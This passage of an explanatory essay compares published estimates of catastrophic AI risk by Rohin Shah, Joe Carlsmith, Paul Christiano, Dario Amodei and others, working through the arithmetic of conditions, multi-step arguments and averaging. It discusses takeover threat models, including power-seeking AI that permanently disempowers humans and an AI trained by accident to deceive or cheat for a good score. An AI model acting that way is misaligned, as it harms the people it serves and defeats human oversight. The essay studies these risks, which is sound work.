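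Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI risk, complained about this in the comments. He had been collecting estimates of AI risk and found them hard to compare because everyone included different things. The 90% figure had three descriptions: the chance that things go well, that AI systems are safe, and that AI doesn't cause extinction by optimising against humans. Dai pointed out that it couldn't fit all three unless Shah believed something very strange. If there is a 90% chance that AI is safe and a 90% chance that it doesn't cause extinction in this way, then the chance that it is unsafe in some other way is 90% − 90%, or zero.

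Shah replied that he had meant the narrow kind of risk throughout and had asked for a note in the transcript to clarify this. He preferred the description about extinction to the other two. He also told readers not to take the number too seriously. He might have said 80% or 95% at another time of day or with slightly different wording, though he doubted he would have said 70% or 99%. Answers of 80% and 95% imply risks of 20% and 5%, which differ by a factor of four.

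When Dai asked about disasters that don't involve extinction, Shah mostly declined to give a number. For example, AI might lead people to settle permanently on values they would have rejected after more thought. Whether that is a catastrophe depends on what people's "actual" values are, and Shah could imagine definitions under which the chance was above 90% and others under which it was close to zero. He did concede that an AI in conflict with humans could ruin the future without killing everybody, and he said the chance of that had to be 10% or less to be consistent with his earlier answer. So even Shah used the 10% sometimes as the risk of extinction and sometimes as an upper limit on a wider risk.

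He gave another reason to be careful with matching numbers. On paper he disagreed a lot with the philosopher Will MacAskill, but after talking it over he thought they agreed about most things except how to add up the considerations. He expected to agree with MacAskill more than with a random safety researcher who also said 90%.

### Shah's conversion

In a later online discussion of the interview, a commenter suggested that Shah's remarks might come across as too optimistic. Shah answered that he and Ord "don't disagree much", and did the arithmetic. His own estimate was 1 in 10 if longtermists take no action. Ord's was 1 in 5 if somebody builds AGI this century. To get rid of his own condition, Shah supposed that action by longtermists halves the risk:

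0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05

Shah's unconditional figure is then 1 in 20, half of Ord's 1 in 10. If AGI does arrive this century, Shah thought his figure would be very slightly higher, because there would be less time to prepare. Ord's would be 1 in 5, about four times as high. Shah considered this gap "really not very much" given how uncertain everything is. It is also no bigger than the gap between the two answers he said he might have given on different days.

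It seems odd that the gap is twofold without the condition and fourfold with it. Ord's figure doubles when he assumes AGI because he thinks there is only a 50% chance of getting it this century. Shah's hardly moves. Either he was nearly certain of AGI this century, or his 1 in 20 had no deadline and simply took for granted that AGI would come at some point. His remark about less time to prepare suggests the second. In that case the 1 in 20 still has to be multiplied by the chance of AGI this century before anyone compares it with Ord's figure. With a 90% chance it becomes 4.5%. With Ord's 50% it becomes 2.5%, and the gap is fourfold again. (In the 2019 interview Shah put AGI within two decades at about 50%, so his figure for the whole century was presumably a good deal higher.)

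Shah was supposing the halving, and he said the 1 in 20 was "very made up", even more so than the 1 in 10. If longtermists' efforts were very successful, he could see the risk falling to 1 in 1,000. If they merely tried surprisingly hard, he guessed 1 in 25 or 1 in 30, because the extra work would probably achieve less than the work before it.

He later thought about worlds where AI advances in a sudden jump, and was so pessimistic about them that he thought he should maybe raise both estimates. He suggested adding about 5 percentage points to his estimate without longtermists, which would make it 15%, and about 4 to his unconditional estimate, which would make it 9%. The commenter joked that people might have to stop citing him as an optimist.

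| Condition | Ord | Shah at first | Shah after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives, no special effort | 40% | 10% | 15% |
| AGI arrives | 20% | just over 5% | just over 9% |
| None | 10% | 5% | 9% |

Ord's 40% is the guess from earlier, which assumes that business as usual doubles his risk from AI, and business as usual isn't quite the same as longtermists doing nothing. The bottom row also ignores the fact that Shah gave no deadline. Even so, the table shows that the matching headline figures had little to do with agreement, because Ord's 10% belongs in the bottom row and Shah's original 10% in the top one. After the change their unconditional estimates are close, at 10% and 9%, but by then the figure people quote for Shah is out of date.

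The two men's estimates also cover different events. Shah confirmed that his covered only misalignment, so if Ord's figure includes misuse or a slow loss of control, some of the remaining gap comes from that difference in scope rather than from disagreement.

### Two meanings of "without intervention"

Shah's conversion starts from what would happen without intervention, a phrase with two meanings that can give very different probabilities. We could learn that nobody intervened and ask how likely catastrophe is given that, or we could imagine removing the intervention while leaving everything else as it is.

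They differ because people usually have reasons for what they do. If no fire engine came to a street last night, the houses there are probably fine, since people call one only when there is a fire, but that isn't a reason to close the fire station.

The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to make safe. If it is hard, the risk of catastrophe is 40% without intervention and 20% with it. If it is easy, the risk is 4% without and 2% with. Intervention halves the risk in both cases, as in Shah's conversion. But people intervene in 90% of the hard cases and only 20% of the easy ones, because the danger is more visible when the problem is hard.

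To impose the condition, take the intervention away everywhere. Hard and easy cases are still equally likely:

(0.5 × 0.40) + (0.5 × 0.04) = 0.22

Now suppose instead that someone only learns that nobody intervened. This happens in a tenth of the hard cases, which is 5% of all cases, and in four fifths of the easy ones, which is 40% of all cases. So the chance that the problem was hard is 5 in 45, or one in nine:

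(1/9 × 0.40) + (8/9 × 0.04) = 0.08

The risk "without intervention" is 22% in one sense and 8% in the other. With nothing assumed, it is 12.8%:

(0.45 × 0.20) + (0.05 × 0.40) + (0.10 × 0.02) + (0.40 × 0.04) = 0.128

Learning that nobody intervened therefore lowers the probability of catastrophe here, even though intervention always helps. The confusion can also make conversions like Shah's badly wrong. Halving the 22% gives 11%, which is slightly below the right answer because some people fail to intervene, but halving the 8% gives 4%, which is less than a third of the right answer.

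Ord discussed the mechanism behind this example in his interview, though he didn't draw the distinction. He said that the more obvious the danger from AI, the less risk there might be, because if catastrophe were certain, you would hope nobody would finish building the AI or turn it on. He didn't think this would work as well as one might hope, since countries built nuclear weapons partly because they were so destructive. He was more worried that the arguments about AI would stay uncertain, so that a reasonable person might put the risk at 20% and some people would accept it. Estimates will also vary, and the people with the lowest ones are the most likely to go ahead.

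Those last worries can reverse the sign of the difference. If nobody intervenes because companies are racing each other and ignore every warning, that suggests people are careless in general, including about the routine fixes Shah was counting on. Someone who learned that nobody had intervened should then expect a higher risk than someone who only imagined a world without the longtermists. Telling which way the difference runs therefore requires an opinion about why people would fail to act.

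Shah's own figure makes most sense as an estimate under an imposed condition. He sees longtermists as one of many groups that argue for caution when people make important decisions, and his 10% is the risk that remains if longtermists stop and the other groups carry on. According to Shah, Ord thinks it clearer not to condition on anything, because it is usually unclear what the condition is. In conversation, though, Ord liked the phrase "without action from longtermists". The phrase identifies whose action is missing, which "business as usual" doesn't, but it doesn't specify whether longtermists have been removed or have looked at the problem and found nothing worth doing.

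### Shah in 2026

Shah, who now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, returned to the question in an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast that Wiblin recorded in December 2025 and Play Podcasts lists under 2 June 2026. Speaking for himself and not for Google, he said that catastrophic misalignment was plausible enough to justify a lot of work, but that he had seen no compelling argument that it happens by default. He accepted that developers could easily train an AI to be deceptive by accident. But he expected them to train it on tasks lasting a week or a month at most, so he thought the natural prediction was an AI that cheats to get a good score at the end of the week, not one with the much longer-term goals needed to take over the world.

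His first worry was the difficulty of overseeing AI that reasons in ways people can't follow. Current systems mostly don't reason that way, so he thought success with them was little evidence of success later, and he didn't base his estimate on how well-behaved they seem. He still expected many of the problems to show up early enough for people to work on them.

Shah's optimism here depends on a different condition than it did in 2019. He agreed with a description of his view on which ordinary alignment techniques, like those Google DeepMind and other companies already use, will probably prevent a catastrophe. That forecast includes safety work, whereas his 90% in 2019 assumed no further contribution from longtermists. It would also be much harder to imagine removing that contribution now, since Shah himself runs one of the teams doing the work.

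## Joe Carlsmith's chain of conditional probabilities

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, multiplied six probabilities and got about 5%, whereas Toby Ord multiplied two numbers to reach his 1 in 10. Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, and gave a probability for each step of his argument to make productive disagreement easier. The same six probabilities also yield several other figures that someone could quote as his estimate of the risk.

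### Six premises and one product

The report is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Such a system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, like scientific research or persuasion. It makes plans to achieve its objectives, and it understands what it would gain from power over people. He worries that power helps with almost any objective, so a system with the wrong objective would try to get power and work against anyone who tried to stop it.

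All six premises concern the years up to 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, which is why he can multiply them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Chance that all premises so far are true | Chance of catastrophe once they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
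| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 9.9% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 24.7% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 38% |
| 5. This ends in the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
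| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | n/a |

Each figure in the last column is the final 5.1% divided by the figure in the column before it. If APS systems become feasible, for example, the risk is 0.051 / 0.65, or about 7.9%. Someone using Carlsmith's numbers can correctly quote 5% to reassure people, or nearly 25% if they take it for granted that powerful AI is coming and will be hard to control.

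The 7.9% still isn't comparable with Ord's 20%. Ord assumes that we create something more intelligent than humanity, whereas Carlsmith's first premise only requires that somebody could build a system that beats us at certain tasks.

### What the 5% covers

Carlsmith calls the product a lower bound because AI could take power before 2070 without all six premises being true. People might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, or deploy one that didn't look attractive to deploy. A system that falls short of the APS definition might also seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, which brings his estimate to 6% or 7%. Those cases would then make up between a sixth and just over a quarter of the risk. In the comments under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a 2021 forum post, he doubted that they made up more than about half. If they made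 up half, the total would be about 10%.

The product is a lower bound only on Carlsmith's own estimate, since a reader who gives the premises lower probabilities will get a lower number. It also covers only disasters caused by misaligned AI that seeks power, which leaves out people who use AI to do harm and misaligned AI that ruins the future without seeking power.

The 5% is also not a purely independent impression. The 65% for the first premise draws partly on expert opinion, and Carlsmith tried to allow for two general doubts about the whole argument within the six probabilities. First, the argument felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions usually turn out wrong. Second, the people he talked to most about AI risk were friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

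A reader therefore can't remove the effect of the doubts, and small adjustments to each step compound. If he had lowered each of the first five probabilities by a tenth of its value, the product without those adjustments would have been 8.7%. He doesn't say how large the adjustments were, but he does report that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and that low and high values for the premises gave anything from about 1% to about 40%.

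### The revision to more than 10%

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives no new probabilities for the premises, but faster progress in AI can't explain the whole increase. If he had become certain of the first premise and changed nothing else, the product would have risen only to 7.9%. He must have raised at least one of the later probabilities, or counted more risk from outside the premises.

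In an essay written after the release of GPT-4, Carlsmith explained that he had decided fairly soon that 5% was too low. He was bothered by the figure of about 8% once APS systems exist, which implied that he would look at machines that outdo humans in science, strategy and persuasion and feel 92% sure that things would be fine. In fact he expected to be very scared. Someone who expects to find such machines more dangerous once she sees them should already assign a higher probability to catastrophe in the case where they exist.

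Carlsmith considered that his later fear might be the mistake. A nervous flyer knows that a crash will seem more likely once she is on the plane, but that is no reason to raise her estimate at home. Carlsmith trusts his future self more than his present one because that self will have seen more evidence, but he admits this is a judgement call. His higher estimate therefore rests partly on how he expects to feel, not only on a new argument about one of the premises.

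The same essay sets a limit on how much more worried a consistent person can expect to become. Suppose she is at 5% and thinks there is a chance *q* that she will later be at 10%. Then *q* can't be more than one half, because a 50% chance of being at 10% already accounts for her whole 5%. In April 2021 Carlsmith should have given himself at most an even chance of ever reaching the estimate he reached thirteen months later. An event with a 50% chance isn't surprising, but the limit is much stricter for people who start much lower. Someone at 0.1% should be at least 99% sure that she will never reach 10%.

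### Whether long chains make the risk look small

The best-known objection to this kind of calculation is that adding premises lowers the answer regardless of the truth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his pessimism about AI, calls this error the multiple stage fallacy. Part of the problem is that people avoid probabilities close to 100%. If someone never assigns any premise more than 80%, her final probability can't exceed 26% with six premises or 7% with twelve, even if the conclusion is certain.

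People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have really come true. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI, and a catastrophe takes three failures. Each failure has a 90% chance in a careless world and a 10% chance in a careful one. Considered separately, each has a 50% chance, and multiplying those gives 12.5%. But the first failure is a strong sign that the world is careless, which makes the next two much more likely. The right answer is nearly three times as high:

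(0.5 × 0.9³) + (0.5 × 0.1³) = 0.365

Carlsmith discusses both problems. He replies that compressing the argument, or just guessing the conclusion, can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that some events do depend on many conditions. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He deliberately kept his probabilities consistent between the versions, which makes the match less reassuring, and he doubts that the shorter version does much to remove the bias.

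One commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected to its 5% estimate. That estimate means 95% confidence that there will be no such catastrophe by 2070, and he thought that careful study of a true claim shouldn't leave anyone 95% confident that it's false. He admitted that it can if the claim is specific enough. For example, if an urn holds balls of seventeen colours, you should expect not to draw the magenta one, but sometimes you will. Carlsmith took the worry seriously but didn't think it had much force without an argument about the evidence.

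Another commenter defended the method, saying that good forecasters often break questions down like this to correct a tendency to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. He added that listing many separate routes to disaster, none of them too improbable, can mislead people into overestimating the risk.

The estimate depends heavily on which outcome is broken into steps. Nate Soares, who reviewed the report, thought it should be survival. If survival requires six things to go right and each has an 80% chance, the same multiplication that made catastrophe look unlikely now makes it 74% likely. Neither list of steps is wrong in itself, but if someone tries both and her probabilities of survival and catastrophe don't add up to 100%, her probabilities for the steps aren't reliable.

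### The reviewers' estimates

Open Philanthropy published twelve people's reviews of the report, which included their own probabilities. The philosopher David Thorstad's overall figure was 0.00002%, or one in five million, and Soares's was above 77%. The median of the twelve is 2.75% and the mean is about 17%, so a summary of the reviews depends on which average it uses.

Most of the difference between Thorstad's estimate and Carlsmith's comes from two premises. Thorstad gave 0.1% to the third, about the difficulty of building safe systems, and 0.5% to the fifth, about permanent disempowerment. If he had used Carlsmith's 40% for both, his product would have been 0.7%, more than 30,000 times his actual result.

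The overall figures can also hide disagreement. David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both put the overall risk at 2%, but Wallace thought there was only a 10% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, and the engineer thought there was a 90% chance. Multiplying each reviewer's remaining probabilities gives the risk if APS systems are feasible by then, which is about 17% for Wallace and 2.5% for the engineer. Wallace's overall figure is less than half of Carlsmith's, but his estimate of the risk if these systems are feasible is about twice Carlsmith's.

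The reviews provide some evidence that multiplying biases answers downwards. Daniel Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall figure was 65%. Open Philanthropy also paid for reviews by 21 superforecasters, people who had forecast outstandingly well on questions that have since been settled. By May 2023 their median answers to the six premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.2%. Their median overall probability was 1%, five times as high. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the product of several medians needn't equal the median of the products, and most of the other reviewers' overall figures are simply the product of their answers.

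In October 2023 Carlsmith wrote that the superforecasters had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view but hadn't changed it much. Their written arguments mostly didn't persuade him, and he wasn't sure how much to trust good forecasters on such long-range questions. He had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less than he does. He was especially unwilling to defer to them on the sixth premise, which they put at 40% and he put at 95%, because whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe is largely a question of ethics.

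### An average over possible worlds

Alex Bates, a health economics modeller, used Carlsmith's premises in 2022 to argue that the risk was lower than people thought. He was competing for a prize from the Future Fund, a charitable fund seeking arguments that might change its estimates of AI risk. Bates surveyed people for a probability on each step, then combined their answers into many synthetic forecasts, which he treated as worlds we might be living in. His headline figure was 1.6%, but the risk was below 1% in 33.2% of these worlds and above 35% in 7.6%.

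He is right that low results are common, because one low probability is enough to make the product low. But his 1.6% is a geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies the odds together and takes a root. His own results imply a higher overall risk, because a 7.6% chance of being in a world with a risk of at least 35% contributes at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, before counting the other worlds.

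A case with two worlds makes the mistake easier to see. Say that a coin toss decides whether the risk is 50% or 0.1%. The geometric mean of the two probabilities is:

√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022

That is 2.2%, or 3.1% if the averaging uses odds, as Bates's did. But in 2,000 such tosses, about 1,000 lead to the dangerous world, where 500 end in catastrophe, and about 1,000 lead to the safe world, where one does. So the chance of catastrophe is 501 in 2,000, or 25%. If a ticket paid $100 after a catastrophe, and somebody could collect, a seller who trusted the 3.1% and charged $3 would lose about $22 per ticket on average.

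The ordinary average of Bates's forecasts was 9.65%, six times his headline figure. A commenter pressed him on this with an example about urns, which can be extended. Suppose someone picks an urn at random and then draws a ball from it, with an overall 10% chance that the ball is dangerous. Two equally likely urns could have risks of 9.9% and 10.1%, or of 19% and 1%. Or there could be a 10% chance of picking an urn with a risk of 99.1% and a 90% chance of picking one with a risk of 0.1%. The overall risk is 10% in all three cases, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 10%, 4.6% and 0.3%. The geometric mean can't be a betting probability, because it changes with how someone describes the same risk.

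Bates defended this method partly by saying that it is a respectable way to combine forecasts, and that he had built his possible worlds from people's forecasts. His critic agreed that it can work well for pooling several people's opinions on one question, but argued that once a person has settled on how likely each possible world is, she should bet according to the ordinary average.

Bates also said that he only weakly preferred the geometric mean, and that the spread of results mattered more than any summary of it. He gave the analogy of a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. You then learn that a terrible electrician called Smith wired some of the houses in the area. The risk is 50% if he wired yours and 1% if he didn't. Someone who knew only the 10% figure might buy expensive insurance. Someone who knew about Smith would first find out who did the wiring, then sell the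 house if it was Smith or save money on insurance if it wasn't.

This is a good argument for publishing the spread, but it doesn't justify the 1.6%. If the average is 10%, the chance that Smith wired the house is about 18%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 2.3%. An insurer who based premiums on 2.3% would charge too little to cover its claims. It's also unclear that AI risk resembles the house. The owner can check the wiring, but Bates's spread comes from disagreement among survey respondents, which may be about things nobody has decided yet, such as how careful AI companies will be.

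### From model to belief

Liam Robins published the steps that took him from an inside view of 37.5% to the 3.38% he reported in 2025, so readers can check them. He multiplied by 0.75 because past predictions of humanity's doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters thought the risk was tiny, and by 0.6 because AI developers and government officials seemed unworried, for a combined factor of 0.09. A copy of his 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum has the same factors but starts from an inside view of 30.63% and ends at 2.76%.

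He called his corrections Bayes factors. A Bayes factor measures how much more or less likely a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it's false, and it should be multiplied by the odds, but he multiplied it by the probability. An inside view of 37.5% is odds of 0.6 to 1. Multiplying by 0.09 gives odds of 0.054 to 1, or a probability of 5.1%, which is about 1.5 times the 3.38% he reported. His method also gave the model little influence on the result. As a commenter noticed, the corrections limited the answer to between 0% and 9%, so even a model that gave 100% would have left him at 9%. Before he started, he had believed the answer was between 1% and 5%.

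The factors also overlap, because superforecasters know that earlier predictions of doom failed and that AI companies are pressing ahead. Using all three factors therefore counts some evidence more than once. And two of the three come from other people's opinions, so only the 0.75 belongs in a figure meant to be averaged. Applying it alone gives about 31%.

In 2026 Robins rejected most of the correction himself. He decided that he could infer little from the silence of developers and officials, since people can miss a danger or see it and carry on. He also dropped the factor for failed prophecies, partly because most of those prophets weren't experts, and partly because nobody would survive to count a correct prophecy of extinction. The second reason is weaker than he thinks, because many of the failed predictions were of famines and wars that would have left plenty of survivors to count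 them.

He kept only the superforecasters, whose median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%, and gave them 60% of the weight. His inside view had risen to 42.22%, so:

(0.6 × 0.88) + (0.4 × 42.22) ≈ 17.42

Robins said that most of the increase came from the new method, and the arithmetic supports this. The old correction would have turned the new inside view of 42.22% into 3.8%, while the new correction would have turned the old inside view of 37.5% into 15.5%.

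The new method is easier to defend, because it makes clear whose opinion he added and how much weight he gave it. But the superforecasters' question was about an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, which isn't the same as the doom in his model. He also admits that the 60% is largely arbitrary and that he could have averaged differently. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same weights gives 4.9%.

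## Paul Christiano's list and Dario Amodei's single figure

Carlsmith split one kind of catastrophe into steps. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano instead gave separate probabilities for several kinds of catastrophe, so his p(doom) could be quoted as 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%. Christiano led OpenAI's work on aligning language models and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic and co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Christiano, is known for a single number, a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

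### Christiano's list

Christiano quoted a few probabilities on a podcast in 2023, saw people misinterpret them, and wrote a post to clear up the confusion. Christiano (2023), in *My views on “doom”*, gave these best guesses:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| **AI takes over** | **22%** |
| Humans build AI systems that take over | 15% |
| The AI that humans build doesn't take over, but it builds smarter AI and a takeover comes later | 7% |
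| **Most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI** | **20%** |
| They die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| They die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| **Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI** | **46%** |
| AI takes over (as above) | 22% |
| Extinction without a takeover (as above) | 9% |
| Some other way, such as going crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments | 15% |

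Christiano defines powerful AI as AI that makes human labour obsolete. He uses "takeover" to mean an outcome in which AI systems govern the world and people have failed to build ones that share our values or care a lot about helping us. A takeover need not kill anyone, and he says the future after one might not even be terrible, though he expects it to be pretty bad on average.

The three figures in bold can't be added together, because the same future can count towards all of them. Rearranging his numbers into outcomes that don't overlap makes this easier to see:

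| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over and most humans die | 11% |
| AI takes over and most humans survive | 11% |
| No takeover, but most humans die | 9% |
| No takeover and most humans survive, but humanity ruins its future in some other way | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

These rows do add up. Takeover is 11 + 11, or 22%. Most humans dying is 11 + 9, or 20%. To get the chance that at least one of those two things happens, somebody who adds 22% and 20% will get 42%, which counts the deadly takeovers twice. The right answer is 31%:

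22 + 20 − 11 = 31

The remaining 15% brings the total to 46%.

The fit isn't perfect. Christiano said in the comments that "most humans" meant more than half, but when he added up the 46% he relabelled the 9% as extinction. He admitted this was imprecise and that he had assumed the two outcomes were about equally likely. A war that killed 60% of humanity and left the rest able to rebuild would belong in the 20% but not in the 46%. If a third of the 9% were cases like this, the 46% would fall to 43%. Another small mismatch is that his figure for deaths stops after ten years and his figure for takeover doesn't, so a takeover that killed most people in year twelve would count as one that most people survived.

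The 54% isn't the probability that things go well, either, because it includes horrible but reversible futures. One reader imagined a dictator whom AI keeps alive and in power for a thousand years, after which humanity recovers.

### What the list assumes

The figures for mass death and for a ruined future apply only if powerful AI is built, and they cover the ten years after that. Christiano gives no date for its arrival, so a figure for this century has to allow for when it arrives. Someone who accepted his 46% for a ruined future but saw only an 80% chance of powerful AI arriving by 2090, ten years before the century ends, would get about 37% by 2100, plus a little for later arrivals. The 15% for takeover by systems that humans build depends less on the definition of powerful AI, because it includes takeovers that happen before AI can do all human intellectual work.

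A reader asked whether the numbers accounted for efforts to prevent the risk. Christiano answered that they were "all-things-considered estimates" and took into account that people will do their best. They are therefore not conditional on a lack of prevention efforts, but we can't tell from his answer how much weight he gave to other people's opinions.

Christiano warned readers not to rely on his numbers. They change from day to day, usually without new evidence, so he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. He suggested treating them as having half a significant figure. He also wrote that only the 15% for human-built systems had much to do with his job, and that he wouldn't recommend deferring even to that. He trusts the other 31 points of the 46%, about two thirds of his largest number, even less, because they come from questions he had thought about "a bit in passing".

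The order of Christiano's figures is more reliable than their size. His estimates may change with his mood, but he counts every takeover as a ruined future, so he can't consistently give a takeover the higher probability.

### Changing the event and changing the condition

Christiano also gave conditional estimates in the comments. He put the chance that human-built AI would take over at about 50% if nobody tried to avoid it, compared with his unconditional 15%. He thought a takeover might be 80–90% likely if the lack of effort continued indefinitely and nothing else went wrong. He doubted that "no effort" was a coherent scenario, because government policy is hard to separate from the precautions a company takes just to sell a good product.

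Christiano's figure rises by 35 points, from 15% to 50%, on the assumption that no one makes any effort. It also rises by 35 points, from 11% to 46%, if his beliefs stay fixed and only the event changes, from a takeover that kills most people to any irreversible damage. The exact match is a coincidence, but there was no reason to expect the choice of event to matter less than the condition. A condition limits which futures are considered, and the event determines which of those count as bad. Christiano puts a lot of probability just outside the narrowest definition, on takeovers that most people survive and on disasters that involve no takeover.

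Someone who thinks that every takeover would kill everybody, and that nothing else could ruin the future, would give all these events the same probability. A commenter reports that Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave about 12% for doom and at least 9% for extinction by 2050. Extinction by 2050 therefore makes up at least three quarters of his probability of doom. For Christiano, extinction within ten years of powerful AI could make up at most 20 of the 46 percentage points, or 43%. Christiano gave the higher probability of doom, but Buterin was more confident that doom would mean everybody dying soon. A reader needs those proportions to convert one man's figure into a probability of the event the other man was estimating.

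The condition attached to a probability can also include part of the event in a way that is easy to miss. The reader whose question had prompted the 50% put the risk above 95% if nobody intervened effectively. Christiano at first took this to mean that nobody tried, but the reader meant that whatever people tried wasn't enough. That condition makes a high probability nearly automatic, because insufficient efforts by definition leave humanity relying on luck.

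### One interview, three headlines

On the Bankless podcast in April 2023, Christiano gave both a "50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level and a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover that kills many or most humans. Bove (2023) used the lower range in the headline *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* led with 50%. Al-Sibai's headline, *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, gave only the top of the lower range.

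Christiano's written list explains why his two spoken figures differ. The 50-50 is close to his 46% for a ruined future, and the 10–20% range includes his 11% for a takeover that kills most people. A journalist could fairly quote him at 11% in a story about machines seizing power and killing most of humanity, or at 46% in one about whether humanity's prospects will survive the arrival of AI, but printing either number without the event it refers to would mislead readers.

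Lists of several people's estimates have the same problem. In March 2023, Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* listed Christiano at 10–20%, below the average person working on AI alignment (30%) and the forecaster Eli Lifland (35%). His 46% figure would have placed him above both. One reader of Christiano's post, whose own estimate of the chance of a ruined future was 80–90%, had thought Christiano's was nearer 20% than 50%. After seeing the 46%, he concluded that they disagreed less than he had supposed.

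### Christiano in 2026

Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He called these all-things-considered estimates and again warned that they were neither precise nor stable.

Christiano's 15% is lower than his earlier 46% and 22%, but it covers only three years, whereas they had no calendar deadline, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean he is less worried. If he still puts the risk of takeover at 22% once sufficiently powerful AI arrives, the 15% implies about a 68% chance that it arrives within the three years (0.15 / 0.22 ≈ 0.68). If he thinks that chance is only 50%, the 15% implies a 30% risk once it arrives. He says that AI might take anywhere from several months to several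 years to fully automate AI research, so the 50% case seems at least as likely. He also expects the yearly risk to grow, since a steady 4% a year would come to only 11.5% over three years.

In the same statement he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. This claim is conditional and gives no probability for the deaths. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) nevertheless included him among those backing a warning of extinction, although he had given no probability for extinction.

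### Amodei's 25%

Amodei gave his best-known figure on stage in Washington on 17 September 2025. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that the interviewer, Jim VandeHei, asked for his p(doom). Amodei replied "I really hate that term", and gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". Axios notes that he had given 25% before. In *P(doom)*, Ronacher (2026) found that Wikipedia listed a range of 10–25% for him.

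Reporters decided for themselves what event Amodei's 25% referred to. Axios defined p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but its post on X described the question as whether AI "ends in disaster". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* said he meant anything from threats to "societal systems" to existential risks. Windows Central connected the 25% with job losses in its title and with "AI dooming us all" in its text. The wording of the question doesn't settle which of them is right, because Amodei objected to its main term before answering and may have chosen his own words to avoid it.

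His later comments don't settle it either. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called belief in inevitable doom false and self-fulfilling, and wrote that he believes deeply in "our ability to prevail". Someone who gives humanity a 75% chance could write that, as could someone who gives it 95%. In September 2026, when he called for the industry to slow down, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) still used his figure from the year before. It also gave an estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, that AI has a more than 10% chance of causing human extinction within a decade. One person could hold both opinions, even though Amodei seems more than twice as worried, because Hubinger's figure covers only extinction within that decade.

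### Which readings his words allow

The phrase "really, really badly" could mean extinction, a takeover, a permanent dictatorship, or a terrible attack with an engineered disease from which humanity eventually recovers. The cause could be AI that escapes control or people who misuse it. Amodei gave no time period, so the 25% could cover ten years or all of the future. He may have assumed that powerful AI arrives, or included the chance that it doesn't. It is also unclear how much he had adjusted for other people's opinions.

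The other half of Amodei's answer, a 75% chance that things go "really, really well", narrows this down a little. Taken literally, it leaves 25% for everything else. Any chance of extinction has to fall within that 25%, on whatever assumptions he was making. He also can't have meant 25% for extinction alone and a further 10% for a permanent dictatorship. A comfortable life under the rule of AI is harder to classify, because Christiano counts it as a takeover and Amodei might count it as a good outcome.

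But few people believe the future must be either wonderful or dreadful, so Amodei may have been dividing up only the extreme outcomes. If he also saw a 20% chance of something in between, his probability of a very bad future would be a quarter of the remaining 80%, or 20%. On any of these readings, he was talking about AI in general, not only Anthropic's products, and about something much worse than a disappointing technology.

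Amodei's company, Anthropic, builds the technology he is warning about and also tries to make it safe. He didn't say whether the 25% takes that safety work into account, and this is a large part of the uncertainty. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised his January essay as a warning of civilisation-level damage "absent smart, speedy intervention". Readers could easily attach that condition to the 25%, but he had given that figure four months earlier without it. Suppose that safety work at Anthropic and elsewhere halves the risk. If the 25% already includes the work, the risk without it would be 50%. If the 25% leaves it out, his actual forecast is 12.5%.

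## Claims about what happens on the present course

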